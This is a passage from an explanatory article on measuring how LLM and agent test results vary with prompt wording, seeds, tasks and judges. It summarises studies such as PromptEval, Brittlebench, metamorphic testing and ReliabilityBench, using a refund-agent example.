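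Writing and checking a wording takes work, however. If that work costs as much as *c* runs, the best number of seeds per wording is

*S* = √(*c* × σ²_seed / σ²_wording)

In the invented example, this gives three or four seeds for *c* = 10 and about eleven for *c* = 100. If wording has almost no effect, the team should keep a few wordings and run more seeds.

Predicting the pass rate on new kinds of refund adds σ²_task / *N* to the variance, which raises the standard error to 21 points. Doubling the number of cases would lower it to 15 points, but doubling the number of wordings would barely change it. A real test would need far more than four cases to estimate any of these figures well.

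A standing instruction that all the cases share needs separate treatment, because poor wording can lower the score on every case, and adding cases won't average out the error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) showed the effect of ignoring such shared choices, using language models to judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With one judge and one wording of its instructions, the usual 95% confidence interval at 2,000 comparisons contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the interval around that one judge's result.

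### Measured splits

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half the variance in a model's results to changes to the input, such as typos, extra characters and paraphrases. They ran each version only once, so their figure includes any random variation, and they call it an upper bound.

On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance to wording and about 80% to the questions. This doesn't contradict Romanou and colleagues, because his figure applies to the average score on 200 questions and theirs applies to single answers.

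Messing also tested whether a small pilot can guide how to use a test budget. On MMLU, the pilot led him to add questions first, then wordings once he had used all the questions. With larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording. Asking each question three times with the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design.

The best use of extra budget was different on a safety benchmark where language models judged the replies, because results varied more between judges than between wordings. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A team that uses a model to judge its agents' runs should therefore include several judges in its pilot.

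For agents, Messing treats the scaffold as part of the prompt. He reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After he included variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

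### Estimating many wordings from few runs

Testing 100 wordings of a shared instruction on 1,000 tasks takes 100,000 runs. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced, runs a small share of these combinations and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that wording *i* succeeds on task *j* is

*P_ij* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_*i* − β_*j*)))

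where θ_*i* is the quality of the wording and β_*j* the difficulty of the task. A wording with a quality of 1 succeeds 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, and 27% of the time on a task of difficulty 2.

PromptEval spreads its runs evenly over wordings and tasks, estimates these values, and combines the observed results with predictions for the missing ones. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the range of scores over 100 wordings with only as many runs as it would take to test two. A team can then report the score of a typical wording and the score of one near the bottom. The lower score may be closer to what an inexperienced user gets.

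The formula assumes that a better wording is better for every task. It can't represent a wording that breaks only the late-return case, so it suits shared instructions better than individual customers' messages. It also uses only one result for each combination, so it doesn't separate the effect of wording from seed noise.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) presents a method that uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. On the agent benchmarks GAIA and ALFWorld, the method had run every prompt at least once by the time it averaged two runs per prompt.

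*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the practice of trying many prompts and reporting the best score. If 20 wordings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The paper's method, SIREN, starts from a shortlist of tuned prompts and adjusts the score and uncertainty of the best-scoring prompt to account for how it was selected.

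### Faults and false alarms

In the largest of these experiments, Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three language models on their own and found violations in 18%. They checked more than 900 of these by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that went too far or not far enough. In one example, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". The program that compared the answers also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

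In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, as in the foreign-currency case. The models did worst on a relation that required the output to change. When the researchers swapped two names in an asymmetrical relation, the models failed to reverse it in 80% of the tests.

Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times and concluded that random variation is not a major concern. However, only 28% of these tests failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in at most half of them. They also didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which may have passed by luck.

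*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents that use tools by checking the final state of a simulated system, for example whether it contained a confirmed flight for the right passenger. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) after changes that included synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Each set of 160 runs covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task, so the whole drop could be explained by agents failing every run of two tasks they had previously passed.

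The choice of metamorphic relation strongly affected the results in tests of robots that follow written instructions. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), adding objects to the scene caused the most violations in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. The violation rate for replacing words with synonyms depended more on how strictly the researchers compared the robots' behaviour.

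Property-based testing has found many faults in the software that agents depend on. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that reads Python libraries and writes property-based tests for them. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 180 suspected bugs found by a similar method. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, so a test that looked only for those would have missed most of the suspected bugs. Of the 33 bugs reported in the inference server SGLang, developers had confirmed 17 and rejected one, and 15 were still pending. Other people had already reported most of the confirmed bugs in inference servers. In both studies an agent wrote the tests, so the results don't show how often property-based tests catch faults in agents themselves. Huo and colleagues consider the approach a useful foundation for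 testing agents, but say that no framework yet covers prompts, models, tools and memory together.

A violation can also be hard to repair. According to *From Untestable to Testable*, the cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters rather than in a line of code. In a multi-agent system, the developer can at least compare the messages recorded for the two wordings and find the first agent that drew a different conclusion. Adding a check after that agent may keep the fault from reaching the final decision, even if the model stays the same.

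### Objections to the variants

A rewording may change the meaning without anybody noticing. For example, "within 30 days" and "within a month" set different deadlines for an order placed on 1 March. One bad variant can also dominate the results. Messing excluded an MMLU wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because the test cut off many of the replies to it. If he had kept it and counted those replies as wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

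Screening catches many such errors. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest kinds. They found that 99.8% of the checked cases kept all the crucial information. But a rewording can keep every fact and still change the emphasis, and careful people may disagree about whether that matters. The team should record such disagreements and report results with and without the disputed variants.

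The variants may also differ from what real users write. Paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to understand than customers' messages, because the model tends to standardise the language. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while the most harmful kind of change to words or characters, such as typos, lowered it by 6.5.

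A team can take wordings from its customers' messages, remove private details, and use each kind of wording about as often as customers do. For messages between agents, it can run the billing agent under many seeds and give the different messages it produces to the refund agent. But a new product has no customer messages yet, and customers may change how they write once they get used to the system. In either case, the measured pass rate applies only to the kinds of wording in the test.

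Some sensitivity to changes in the input is correct, too. A customer who mentions a broken zip first and the wrong colour second may be indicating which problem matters more, so changing the order could reasonably change the reply. A system that denies every refund would also pass a test that checks only for unchanged answers. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore combines seven kinds of change that preserve the meaning with one that alters it. A refund test could move the return date past the deadline and check that the decision changes.

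Varying the input on purpose works as a test when the rules determine the answer. For a policy question with two nearly equal options, nobody can say which decision a rewording should produce. If the committee approves under half the wordings and rejects under the others, the test shows that the wording determined the outcome, and a person still has to choose between the options.
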